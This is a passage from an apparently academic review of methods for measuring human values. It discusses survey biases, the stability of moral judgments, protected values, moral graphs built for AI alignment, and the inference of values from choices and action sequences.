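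To get around this, Elster and colleagues split each sample into thirds by how much people valued something. The top third mostly rated themselves above others, and the bottom third mostly did the opposite. This analysis has a similar weakness, because if people are selected for their high self-ratings, those ratings will tend to be higher than any other rating that is only loosely related to them. The result for power is stronger evidence, because even the third who valued power most thought it mattered at least as much to other people, and selection would not produce that pattern.

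Forced choice does not solve the problem, because respondents can still choose the value that sounds best.

### Habits of answering

Some people agree with almost everything or prefer the high end of a scale. If this response style raises all of a person's ratings equally, the order of their values stays the same. But ratings that reach the top of the scale can't go higher, so they tie. The response style also distorts correlations between values.

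Suppose that two values truly conflict, so that people who care more about one care less about the other. Suppose also that each person adds a fixed amount to every answer, and that this amount is unrelated to their values. The observed correlation is then

(r + k) ÷ (1 + k),

where r is the true correlation and k is the variance of the answering habit divided by the variance of either value. With r = −0.3 and k = 0.5, the result is +0.13. The habit varies only half as much as the values, yet the conflict has disappeared from the data.

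Something similar may have happened in *Validating the dual evolutionary foundations of political values in a US sample* (Lavender Forsyth, Chaudhuri and Atkinson, 2023). The researchers gave 489 Americans a questionnaire with portraits for Schwartz's nineteen values and a slider from 0 to 100. Achievement is opposite benevolence on Schwartz's circle, but the two correlated positively. Self-direction should oppose tradition and conformity, but it did not correlate negatively with either. The researchers concluded that their achievement and self-direction scores did not represent what they had intended, and they set aside their predictions about both values.

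The researchers do not attribute the positive correlations between values such as ambition and kindness to response style, and their results do not show whether it is the cause. They averaged the raw answers, so a general habit of giving high ratings could explain the correlations. But ambition and kindness may really go together among the people they recruited. Each score also came from only two or three items.

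Centring would remove a fixed habit of this kind, and GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends it for the 21-item portrait questionnaire. But centring, like ranking, also makes values appear to conflict, because each person's centred scores must add up to zero. If the scores for n values are equally spread out and unrelated before centring, they will correlate at −1 ÷ (n − 1) afterwards. The correlation is −0.11 for ten values but −0.5 for three, so a researcher who centres answers about only three values should expect them to look opposed even if they are unrelated.

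Researchers can guard against both errors by analysing both the raw and the centred scores. Elster and colleagues did so and got very similar results. When the results differ, as they well might in the American data, a positive correlation in the raw scores is not good evidence that two values are compatible, and a negative correlation in the centred scores is not good evidence that they conflict.

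### Ratings without reasons

A person can sincerely rate honesty as supremely important without ever having thought about it. In 1998 the psychologists Gregory Maio and James Olson argued that many values are truisms, meaning that almost everyone agrees with them, so people rarely have to defend them or work out why they hold them. The idea goes back to William McGuire, who studied beliefs such as that it is good to brush one's teeth after every meal. People were sure of these beliefs but easily became less sure when someone argued against them, because they had never practised defending them.

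Maio and Olson reasoned that if values are like this, merely thinking about the reasons for a value should change how people rate it. In their experiments, people who analysed their reasons for values such as equality and helpfulness changed their ratings more than people who did not. The effect was weaker when the researchers first gave people arguments for the values.

If Maio and Olson are right that values are truisms, a respondent may give honesty a top rating only because they have never heard anyone speak against it. Widespread agreement would not show that a value is fundamental either, since agreement is part of what makes a belief a truism. Benevolence could rank first in dozens of nations because people everywhere repeat that kindness is good.

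One reply is that running out of reasons is also the usual sign that someone values a thing for its own sake. People use their values to justify other opinions and may seldom need to justify the values themselves. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a lack of reasons whether a value is deep or empty.

People can hold a value deeply without having reasons for it, but a rating still does not measure how deeply they hold it. Two people can both give honesty the highest score even though one would abandon it after a short argument and the other would not. This affects the ranking for a whole group less, because if thinking about a value leads some people to raise their rating and others to lower it, the average may hardly change.

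### Asking the same question again

A rating or choice is poor evidence of a lasting value if the same person would answer differently next week. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people's choices stay the same, using invented pairs of patients who both needed the only available kidney. Participants chose between 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order each time. In one pair, one patient would gain 25 years of life but work only 10 hours a week, while the other, who had already waited longer, would gain 20 years and work 30 hours.

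When nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, at most 1% of answers differed from the person's own usual choice. Boerstler and colleagues put the average for controversial pairs at 10–18%, and the four pairs that really divided participants had rates between 10% and 14%. Someone who answered by tossing a coin twenty times would depart from their more common answer about 41% of the time. The samples were small, with 19 people in one study and 52 in the other. Only 5 of the 52 were perfectly consistent.

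Most of the instability seems to come from close decisions rather than carelessness. In the larger study, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. They were also less consistent when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with 404 people who completed three to five valid sessions. On average, people changed 6–20% of their answers, depending on the pair. The figure may be higher for the general public, because the 404 were those among 1,410 participants who kept coming back and passed the attention checks, and they were probably more careful than the rest.

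A changed answer can mean that someone wavered over a close call or that they now weigh the patients' features differently. To tell these apart, Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session, estimating how much weight the person gave to features such as years of life gained, dependent children and past violent crimes. They then used the models from two sessions to predict choices between 10,000 random pairs of patients, and measured how often the predictions agreed beyond what chance would produce. Someone whose answers changed but whose models make similar predictions probably wavered over close calls, but if the predictions differ too, the person may have changed how they weigh the features.

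Splitting participants at the median on each measure gave four groups.

| | Models agree more | Models agree less |
|---|---|---|
| Answers more consistent | 147 people | 49 people |
| Answers less consistent | 55 people | 153 people |

The 55 people with inconsistent answers but similar models are the clearest case of noise. They took many features into account in every session, so many of their choices may have been close. The 153 people in the last cell are harder to interpret. The weights they gave to the features shifted a lot, which could mean they changed their minds, but random answers would also produce a different model each time. They answered faster than the group of 55, which fits random answering.

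Even the more consistent participants changed somewhat, relying on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell from choices alone why someone changed. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less (a correlation of −0.12), which suggests that not all of the change was noise, since pure noise should not depend on the gap between sessions. The effect is weak, and fatigue could produce it too.

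In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then repeated them about a week later. On average, 14% of answers crossed from one side of the seven-point scale to the other, and those answers moved by an average of 3.6 points.

In a third round, 241 of these people answered again. Those who had switched once were more likely to switch again, whereas answers changed for good reasons should have lasted. Only 16% said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about any of the dilemmas, and they accounted for about a fifth of the switches. So most of the switches did not come from reflection, or at least not from reflection that people remembered.

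Questions about general principles do not clearly produce more consistent answers than dilemmas do. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two studies that gave people the Moral Foundations Questionnaire twice. The correlations between the two sets of answers ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 in one study and from 0.46 to 0.75 in the other, compared with an average of 0.66 for the six dilemmas.

Random changes do limited damage to a group's ranking. If a share p of people would choose honesty over loyalty on reflection, and each answer has a chance e of flipping, the observed share is

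p(1 − 2e) + e.

If 70% of respondents prefer one value to another, and each answer has a 10% chance of being flipped by mistake, the survey will show about 66% preferring it. Such errors narrow the gap between the two values but do not reverse their order, provided that answers are equally likely to flip in either direction.

A single person's ranking is much less reliable, and the best remedy is to ask the same questions again and average the answers. If the two sets of answers correlate at 0.66, their average has a reliability of about 0.80 by a standard formula. But averaging also treats a real change of mind as noise. If someone decides between the two rounds that past crimes should not count, the average will still show them giving those crimes half their former weight.

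### Comparing countries

Translation can change a question even when every word is correct. Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, give the example of "talkative", which can sound like a criticism in German, Portuguese or Samoan. Local norms can also affect answers. A Chinese respondent who agrees that they are helpful and unselfish may partly be reporting *renqing*, a set of social rules that requires generosity. The more researchers adapt the wording to each place, the less certain they can be that they are asking everyone the same thing.

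A questionnaire can also omit values that matter a great deal in some places, and a value that is not on the list cannot come first, however much people care about it. Schwartz's list, for example, covers only part of filial piety, the Confucian duty to parents and ancestors, under "honouring parents". Filial piety has its own questionnaires, but researchers have rarely used them outside Chinese-speaking countries.

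The points on a rating scale may mean different things in different countries. Suppose a researcher wants to compare how much Germans and Chinese people value security. Answers to the items about security should be correlated in both countries, and each item should be as closely related to the underlying value in one country as in the other. But to compare averages, the researcher needs a stricter condition called scalar invariance, which means that people who care equally about security tend to give the same answers whichever country they live in.

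Few questionnaires pass this test. Sheppard and colleagues reviewed 233 publications and found no evidence on whether the Schwartz Value Survey, which Schwartz and Bardi used for their ranking, passes or fails. They advise against using it across cultures. The 21-item portrait questionnaire did better, passing in part in China, Germany and Russia for three of Schwartz's four broad groups of values, all but openness to change. The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire failed, but a 2023 revision passed in 19 countries for every foundation except purity.

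Small errors matter when comparing countries because countries differ so little. In one study of 19 countries that Sheppard and colleagues cite, country accounted for only 4% of the variation in people's ratings on the short portrait questionnaire. A slight national preference for high answers could easily be as large as the difference a researcher is looking for. Centring removes this preference only if it affects all values equally.

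Ranking values within a country requires items for different values to be equally easy to endorse. Scalar invariance does not test this. It tests whether people in different countries, such as Germany and China, use the scale alike, which a ranking within one country does not require. The portrait for power describes a man who wants expensive things. If he instead wanted enough money never to depend on anyone, more people would probably say he was like them. Power's last place therefore partly reflects the wording, although Schwartz and Bardi found much the same order when they split the items for each value in half.

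People may also judge themselves against their neighbours. In a village where everyone keeps the religious festivals, a man who misses a few may think of himself as not very traditional, while a city-dweller who keeps only two may think of himself as traditional. The psychologist Steven Heine and colleagues called this the reference-group effect in 2002. It makes societies look more alike than they are and can reverse their order. Centring does not fix it, because neighbours set a different standard for each value. Concrete questions, such as how many festivals a person kept last year, should help, as should forced choices, in which people compare two of their own values instead of comparing themselves with others.

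Finally, a ranking depends on who answers. Lavender Forsyth and colleagues recruited their American sample online. The participants' average age was 31, and 59% did not identify with any religious or spiritual group. Their average political position was 31 on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right). On average, they rated tradition 43 out of 100 and caring for people close to them 85. A sample of older churchgoers would very likely have rated tradition higher. Researchers can give extra weight to underrepresented groups, but this works only if the members who took part resemble those who did not. Weighting cannot correct for a group that is missing altogether, as black Africans were from the thirteen general samples used to produce the worldwide order.

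## Questions that test how deep a value goes

Suppose a woman rates protecting the environment 7 for importance and enjoying life 4. Nobody can tell from this whether she would give up one holiday flight for the environment's sake or every flight for the rest of her life, because the questionnaire didn't specify an amount of either. Baron and Leshner (2000) argue in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* that ratings from the surveys descended from Rokeach's have no clear implications for how much of one value a person would sacrifice for another. When someone changes a rating, they may just have read the item differently the second time.

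Researchers test how deep a value goes by asking people what they would trade for it and why they hold it, having them judge particular cases, and pointing out where they contradict themselves.

### Refusing to trade

Baron and Spranca's *Protected Values* (1997) defines a protected value as one that resists trade-offs with other values, particularly economic ones. In economic terms, no amount of money can make up for the loss of the protected thing. Baron and Spranca trace such values to rules about what people may do, rather than to concern with results alone. If they are right, someone for whom forests are a protected value would think destroying a small forest as bad as destroying a large one, and would refuse to buy shares in a logging company even if the purchase changed nothing. This person would also be angry at the idea of a trade and tend to deny that anyone really has to make one.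 Lim and Baron found this pattern in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States. Neither posturing nor strength of feeling seemed to explain it, which is some reason to think that refusing to trade is more than rating a value very highly.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's definition gives more weight to the community. He calls a value sacred if a moral community treats it as having infinite or transcendent worth, so that its members may not even compare it with ordinary goods such as money. If a value is sacred in this sense, people should be outraged by someone who merely considers trading it for such goods. In experiments published in 2000, Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could pay $1 million for a young boy's liver transplant or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. People condemned him if he chose the other needs. They also thought less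 of him if he saved the boy after long thought than if he did so at once. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, long thought improved their opinion of him.

People can express outrage at a stranger in a story without giving anything up. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) surveyed people with a stake in a real dispute: 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. They classed people as absolutists if they rejected a compromise no matter how much it would benefit their own side. 46% of the settlers were absolutists about giving up land, and roughly 80% of the refugees were absolutists about the right of Palestinians to return to their former homes.

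Each person then read one of three versions of a peace deal, chosen at random. In one of the settler experiments, the basic version had Israel give up 99% of the West Bank and take in no refugees. A second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. In the third, the Palestinians also gave up their claim to a right of return. The basic deal already kept refugees out of Israel, so this concession was largely symbolic.

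The added incentive made non-absolutists less hostile to the deal but made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. The symbolic concession had the opposite effect on absolutists. Among the settlers, it cut the odds of intense support for a violent response to about a quarter.

This backfire effect is better evidence of a distinct kind of value than a refusal alone, because someone who was only holding out for a higher price should welcome a higher offer. The evidence is limited, though, because the deals were hypothetical and absolutists may differ from their neighbours in other ways, such as how much they trust the other side.

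People can also come to hold something sacred quickly. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes a study in which Morteza Dehghani and colleagues asked 75 Iranians about their country's nuclear programme. Those who thought Iran should keep the programme no matter what expressed more anger at a disarmament deal when it included $40 billion. The programme was fairly new and had no religious significance, so refusing to trade is poor evidence that a value is old or will last.

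### How firm the refusals are

Many refusals are less absolute than they sound. Baron and Leshner read 50 students a list of 13 acts and asked whether each was unacceptable however great the benefits. On average, the students ruled out 57% of the acts. Only 28% ruled out eating tuna when the boats kill many dolphins, while 90% ruled out a company dumping its rubbish in a river. When the interviewer asked for a benefit that would justify an act they had ruled out, the students could think of one about half the time, but they withdrew only about a tenth of their refusals.

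In a later experiment, researchers asked some people to think of such benefits for half of the items on a list. Their refusals fell from 48% to 34% on those items but hardly changed on the other half (46% to 47%). Thinking of exceptions weakens refusals, but people seldom do it unless asked.

Baron and Leshner also varied the risk of harm. Suppose that a new kind of wheat has a chance q of bringing a benefit worth B and a chance p of causing a loss of size L. Someone who weighs the expected results will approve the wheat if

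q × B > p × L.

If the loss is infinitely bad, the right-hand side is infinite however small p is, so no benefit could justify any risk. Forty-nine people judged wheat that might do various kinds of harm, from stomach aches to the extinction of several species. The table shows how often they approved it when the benefit was certain. A case is "protected" when the person said the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or unacceptable even then.

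| Chance of harm | Cases not protected | Protected cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 8% |

People often accepted a tiny risk of the harm they had ruled out. They might have been treating a one-in-ten-million chance as zero, so another experiment also varied the number of harms, from 1 to 125. People with protected values were more willing to accept a few violations than many, although by their own account the number should not matter.

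Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". That describes the claim of infinite worth well, but it slightly understates how firmly people hold the values. At every level of risk in the table, people were far less willing to approve the wheat in protected cases. Part of that gap arises because people more often held protected values against the worse harms, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it. Most refusals also remained unchanged after the search for exceptions.

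Another paper titled *Protected Values* (Tanner and Medin, 2004) found that framing, or describing the same outcomes differently, did not change the choices of people with strong protected values but easily swayed people with few of them. In 2012, the neuroscientist Gregory Berns and colleagues let people auction off their stated positions for real money. Those who had said that no sum would make them switch were much less likely to sell.

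When someone refuses to trade away a value, it is worth asking whether they would accept a smaller harm, a lower risk or an exception. If they still refuse, there is good reason to think the value is deep.

Ranking values by the number of refusals alone gives a strange order. When Baron and Leshner asked 52 people about cuts to government programmes, 71% protected enforcement of laws against fishing that kills dolphins painfully, but only 46% protected emergency famine relief in Africa. These people probably don't care more about dolphins than about starving Africans. They may have had a firmer rule against cruelty than against failing to help, which fits Baron and Spranca's view that protected values are about actions.

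### Asking what lies underneath

A widow may refuse to sell her wedding ring because of the marriage it stands for. Her refusal shows that the ring matters to her, but a researcher has to ask her why. One question is whether she would still value the ring if she got nothing else from it.

*Which intrinsic values set different demographic groups apart?* (2018) reports a study by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes online tools for better reasoning. Participants sorted 60 items into things they did not value, things they valued only for what they led to, and things they valued intrinsically. Seventy-seven percent valued their own happiness intrinsically.

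Many people find the question confusing. The researchers gave participants a short quiz and asked them to define intrinsic value, then removed about 30% of the data because of poor answers. Of the 215 people left, 147 identified at least partly with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, so the 77% figure can't be generalised to the public. Even people who understand the question may answer it badly. For example, someone who has always had friends can't easily imagine friendship without the company, help and fun that come with it.

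An interviewer can start with something concrete, such as a wish for a heavier car, and keep asking why it matters until the person runs out of reasons. Market researchers call this laddering. To combine many interviews, researchers count how often people give one thing as the reason for another. Something that people often give as a reason but seldom explain further is probably an end in itself. Something that people want for many different ends, such as money, is a useful means.

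These counts separate ends from means, but they do not show which of two ends a person would put first. Repeated questioning can also lead people to come up with reasons they did not have before, because it is awkward to keep answering that something just matters. This could happen often if Maio and Olson are right that people rarely think about why they hold their values.

### Moral graphs

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) combined "why" questions with comparisons between values. They wanted a description of human values that developers could use to train the language models behind chatbots. Their participants were 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and politics. Each chose one of three questions someone might ask a chatbot, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl considering an abortion.

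A chatbot built on the language model GPT-4 then asked the participant what a good reply should take into account. If the participant answered with a rule or slogan, the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule was meant to make possible, or about a time when the participant had lived by it. It summarised the answers on a "values card", which lists what the person pays attention to when making such a choice. The card leaves out purely practical considerations. For example, if someone is picking a restaurant for a talk with an old friend, the card would include the intimacy of the place but not its opening hours. The process produced a card for 97% of participants, including some who had started from "Abortion is murder".

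Next, participants judged which values were wiser. In this method, value A is wiser than value B in some context if a person who learns to choose by A no longer needs B there. A might clarify what was really important about B, or balance B against something else that matters. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the character had become wiser. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The values and arrows form the moral graph.

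To turn the graph into an order, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, the method by which Google first ranked web pages. Imagine someone walking around the graph. From each value they usually follow an arrow to a wiser one, but sometimes they jump to a value at random, as they always do when no arrow leads onwards. A value's score is the share of time the walker spends there. In the standard version, where the walker follows an arrow 85% of the time if there is one,

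score of v = j + 0.85 × the sum of (score of u ÷ number of arrows leaving u),

where u stands for each value with an arrow to v, and j is the chance of arriving at v by a random jump.

Suppose participants think listening is wiser than reciting rules, and helping someone reach their own decision is wiser than listening. Listening and helping with the decision have each won one comparison, so a count of wins would leave them tied. PageRank gives reciting rules 0.18, listening 0.34 and helping with the decision 0.47. Helping scores higher than listening because it beat a value that had itself won a comparison.

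The full graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. After seeing where their own value had ended up, 89% of participants thought its position was fair. Klingefjord and colleagues also looked at people who said in the interview that they had had or considered an abortion. The value these people expressed most often, "informed autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more votes came in, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. The researchers see this as a sign that the method finds expertise without anyone naming the experts in advance, though a single value is weak evidence for that.

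The arrows formed only one small loop, but 85 values can form 3,570 pairs, and a graph with only 100 arrows has few places where a contradiction could appear. The stories are a bigger problem. The researchers had GPT-4 write them so that each change of value looked like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Having half of the participants read a story in which the change runs the other way would show how much of the agreement comes from the writing.

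People can also judge a value wise in this sense without holding it deeply. Participants could endorse a value they had never lived by, and the value they judged wiser in one context may not be the one they would choose in another. The graph is therefore better evidence of what people admire on reflection than of what they would refuse to give up.

### Estimating weights from judged cases

People may apply a value consistently without being able to name it, so researchers can collect a person's judgments on many cases and work out which considerations predict them. Over and Greenberg did this with 359 Americans in *How To Understand Your Morality, Using Data* (2025). Each person rated about 130 of 323 short scenarios from 0 (not at all immoral) to 5 (extremely immoral). In one scenario, someone cooks and eats the family dog after a car has killed it. Of the 118 people who rated this scenario,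 26% chose the highest rating and 8% chose the lowest.

Two language models had scored every scenario on 38 moral considerations, such as dishonesty and physical pain, and a person had settled any sizeable disagreement between them. Over and Greenberg then fitted a separate equation to each participant's ratings:

rating = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error.

Here x₁ might be the amount of dishonesty in the scenario, and b₁ the weight this participant gives to dishonesty. Someone with a weight of 0.6 for dishonesty and 0.3 for emotional pain condemns one extra point of dishonesty as much as two extra points of pain. Over and Greenberg reduced the 38 considerations to the 15 that were most useful for prediction and easiest to interpret, including loyalty, unfairness, property rights, and harm to vulnerable people.

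For the median participant, the 15 considerations explained 47% of the variation in ratings. That is respectable, because people often change their answers to the same moral question between sessions, and no equation could predict those changes. More than half of the participants needed eight or fewer considerations, and nobody needed more than 13. Dishonesty was the most widely used, with a positive weight for 86% of people.

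The other 14% may still care about honesty. A lie that hurts a friend involves dishonesty, emotional pain and disloyalty. If the lies in a person's scenarios usually come with pain and disloyalty, the equation can predict that person's condemnation from those two and give dishonesty a weight of zero. Over and Greenberg acknowledge this. A zero weight is therefore weak evidence that a value is missing, while a large weight is better evidence that it matters.

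The equation also can't represent a protected value, because it adds up considerations, and enough of one can always make up for another. A person who would never excuse betrayal, whatever it achieved, gets a large weight for loyalty, much like a person who would excuse it for a good enough reason. The participants didn't have to give anything up, and they might weigh the same considerations differently in a real dilemma.

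### Choosing the next question

Rating 130 scenarios is tedious. Adaptive questioning, which computer scientists call active learning, shortens the task by using a person's earlier answers to choose the next question.

Suppose two patients need the same kidney. One would gain more years of life, and the other has a dependent child. A researcher wants to know how many extra years would offset having the child, and assumes that the answer is between 0 and 16. The first question uses a difference of 8 years. If the person picks the parent, the answer must be above 8, so the next question uses 12. Four answers narrow the range to a single year. A randomly chosen question might have used 2 years, but someone who picks the parent at 8 years would also do so at 2.

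The method is efficient because it relies heavily on early answers, but this also means that an early mistake can distort the estimate. If the person's true figure is 6 but they pick the parent by mistake in the first question, every later question will use a figure between 8 and 16, and the estimate will end up near 8. Better versions allow for mistakes. In a Bayesian version, researchers assign a probability to each possible set of weights and ask the question that should reduce the uncertainty most.

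Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* that even these versions rely on assumptions that moral preferences can violate. Preferences have to stay the same during the questioning, whatever the order of the questions, but people often form a view of an unfamiliar problem while answering. The researcher also has to choose the right kind of model. Most use a weighted sum, but someone might follow a rule, such as favouring anyone under 50, or care more about dependants when the patient is young. The answers also must not be too noisy, but people waver when the choice is close.

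Keswani and colleagues simulated people who violated each assumption and compared adaptive questions with random ones. When a simulated person with five features to consider switched to using only the most important one after ten questions, the Bayesian method was outperforming random questions again within about ten more. With ten features and a switch after 20 or 30 questions, adaptive methods did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse. When the simulated person used a very different kind of rule from the model's, adaptive questions lost most of their advantage.

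The effect of noise depended on its source. The Bayesian method kept its advantage when people had fixed weights but made errors in comparing the patients. When the weights varied from one question to the next, it rarely did better than random questioning. These simulations show how adaptive questioning can fail, but not how often it fails with real people. A researcher who suspects that people are still making up their minds could also ask some random questions and repeat a few early ones at the end.

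### Letting people reconsider

When two of a person's answers conflict, a researcher can average them or let the person decide which to keep. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports what people do when they can reconsider their answers. After a pilot with 148 people and a first study with 451, the researchers ran an experiment with 1,313. Participants judged five pairs of cases on a six-point scale. The researchers considered the two cases in each pair morally equivalent, but participants rated them differently 62% of the time.

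Everyone then judged the cases again. One group saw them on separate screens, as before. Another saw both cases of a pair on one screen. A third also saw each pair together, but first looked at their own earlier answers and said whether these were consistent. The first two columns cover only the pairs that participants had rated inconsistently, while the last covers all five pairs.

| Second round | Narrowed the gap | Closed the gap | Average fall in total inconsistency |
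|---|---|---|---|
| Separate screens | 56% | 38% | 23% |
| Same screen | 68% | 52% | 38% |
| Same screen, after checking consistency | 66% | 51% | 48% |

Some of these gaps would have narrowed by chance, because two answers that are far apart once will often be closer the next time. But chance alone should not reduce the total gap across all five pairs, which fell from 5.16 points to 3.16 out of a possible 25. Seeing the cases together clearly helped. The consistency check may have helped further, but the difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. Participants who admitted they had been inconsistent were more likely to revise their answers, though some of them changed nothing, and other participants became more consistent without admitting any inconsistency.

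This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use people's moral judgements as evidence, because people will correct many of the contradictions in their first answers. But 30% of the inconsistent pairs stayed the same, and 7% became more inconsistent. Some of these participants may have disagreed with the researchers that the two cases were equivalent. Other participants may have made their answers match only because seeing two similar cases on one screen suggested that they should.

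Showing options together can also change which values people apply. Bartels (2008) asked people to judge decisions to cause harm. When they saw one option at a time, their approval depended partly on the moral rules they endorsed. When they saw both, it depended on the total harm, and the difference between doing harm and allowing it no longer affected their ratings. A researcher who always shows the options together may therefore conclude that people care most about reducing harm, while one who shows them separately may find more attachment to rules.

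## Inferring values from recorded choices

The way a researcher words or lays out a question can change the answer. Researchers can avoid this by studying choices that people made for their own reasons, such as what they bought, whom they helped and whether they returned a lost wallet. But people rarely record why they made a choice, so the researcher has to infer the reason, and several values may explain the same choice equally well.

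### What consistent choices establish

In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson set out to remove "utility", or how much a person wants something, from economics, because most economists thought nobody could measure it. Economists usually started from a person's preferences and derived their choices. In revealed preference theory, which grew out of Samuelson's work, choices come first and a preference ordering is only a formal way to describe them, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains.

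Samuelson's central rule is that someone who picks A when they could have had B should not pick B on another occasion when they could have had A. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces what followed. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the rule and showed that the stronger version had the same implications for what people buy as the older theory of preferences. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. Economists now use such functions to predict choices they have not yet observed.

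Suppose Maya has $20 to divide between herself and a food bank. In March she gives $5 and keeps $15, so she prefers that outcome to keeping all $20. In April her employer offers to double every gift, so if she gave $2.50, the food bank would get $5 and she would keep $17.50. That is $2.50 more for her than in March and the same amount for the food bank, yet she gives nothing and keeps $20. No single ranking of these outcomes fits both choices.

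Maya fails Samuelson's test, but her values may have been the same in both months. Perhaps she doesn't want her employer to take credit for her generosity. If so, a doubled gift and an ordinary one are different things to her, and her choices do not conflict. The economist Amartya Sen argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. This is a problem for researchers who try to infer people's values from their choices alone.

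Passing the test does not identify a value either, since a ranking of outcomes does not show the reasons behind it. *Private and Public Preferences* describes a man who joins a riot against the government. His action shows that he would rather riot than not, which is a truism, but it does not show that he wants a new government. He may only think it dangerous to stay out of the riot.

### From choice frequencies to weights

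People do not always make the same choice when given the same options. The random utility model allows for this, unlike Samuelson's rule, and the formula that converts paired survey choices into gaps between values also works for recorded behaviour. Researchers divide an option's appeal into parts and estimate the weight of each part from how often people choose the option when that part changes.

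Suppose that Tom finds a great many wallets, each with $20 in it. He returns 80% of them when someone is watching and 50% when nobody is. The log-odds of returning a wallet are

watched: ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 1.39

unwatched: ln(0.5 ÷ 0.5) = 0.

Let h be the pull of honesty, s the pull of being seen to do the right thing, and c the cost of returning the wallet, which includes the lost money and the trouble of finding the owner. Then

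watched: h + s − c = 1.39

unwatched: h − c = 0.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives s = 1.39. The researcher can separate the effect of being seen from the other influences on Tom's choices only because he was watched some of the time. If someone had been watching every time, there would be one equation with three unknowns, and the researcher could not rule out that Tom was very honest and had no interest in his reputation.

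The 50% figure for when Tom is unwatched shows only that his concern for honesty and his desire for the money are equally strong. It doesn't measure how honest he is or how much honesty matters to him. He could care little about either, or he could care a great deal about honesty and be desperate for the money.

To tell these apart, the researcher has to vary the amount of money in the wallet. Suppose Tom also finds wallets containing $60, and returns 27% of those when nobody is watching. The log-odds are about −1, so the extra $40 has lowered them by 1. If every dollar has the same effect, each lowers the log-odds by 0.025, and the first $20 lowers them by 0.5. Honesty, less the trouble of finding the owner, must raise them by 0.5 to offset this. Being seen is worth about $55 to him (1.39 ÷ 0.025).

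Even these modest results depend on several assumptions. Being seen has to add the same amount whatever the wallet contains, and the watched and unwatched occasions must not differ in any other way that matters. If Tom finds most of the watched wallets near a police station, the estimate of how much he cares about being seen will include the convenience of handing them in. An experimenter can prevent this by deciding at random which wallets Tom finds in front of other people, but a researcher working from existing records usually can't.

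The weights are also relative to how erratic Tom is. If every weight and the random error both doubled, he would return wallets exactly as often as before. Someone whose return rates are all closer to 50% may have weaker values than Tom, or may just be less predictable. Comparing the weights one person gives to honesty and money is therefore safer than comparing the weights two people give to honesty.

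Finally, the researcher named h "honesty", but it covers whatever leads Tom to return a wallet he could safely keep, including sympathy for the owner and fear of hell.

### Recovering goals from sequences of actions

Many actions make sense only as steps towards something later. A woman who spends every Saturday morning on a bus may value visiting her mother rather than the ride itself. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, infers goals from whole sequences of actions. The researcher lists the situations a person can be in, the actions open to them in each, and where each action leads. A "reward function" assigns a number to each situation or action according to how good it is for the person. The computer searches for rewards that would make the observed actions a sensible plan.

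This search needs an assumption about how people get from goals to actions. A common one, Boltzmann rationality, extends the random utility model to sequences. The chance that a person takes action a in situation s is proportional to

exp(β × Q(s, a)).

Q is the immediate reward of the action plus the rewards that would follow if the person then acted as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. Getting on the bus may have a negative immediate reward but a high Q, because it leads to the visit. β measures how reliably the person picks the better action.

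Varying the conditions helps, as it did with the wallets. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone's behaviour in one setting may be compatible with infinitely many reward functions. They prove that an observer who can choose the settings freely needs only a small number of them to recover the rewards, apart from differences that never affect behaviour. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same actions as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because their relative spacing is the same.

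The proof assumes that the person always acts optimally. It also excludes anyone who is indifferent to everything, because such a person might do anything. Researchers who study the past cannot choose the settings, so they have to hope that wars, migrations and changes in the law varied the conditions.

Computer scientists have begun to apply these ideas to whole societies. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) assume that members of a society largely agree on what each value means in practice, such as which ways of driving are safe, but give the values different weights. Their program estimates the shared meanings, sorts people into groups with similar weights and works out how each group would act.

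In addition to records of conduct, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' program needs data on which of each pair of action sequences better serves each value and which the person prefers overall. They consider it risky to rely on conduct alone, because the rewards inferred from it might be enough to identify the best behaviour but not to rank the rest. Their method is therefore closer to active elicitation than most inverse reinforcement learning is.

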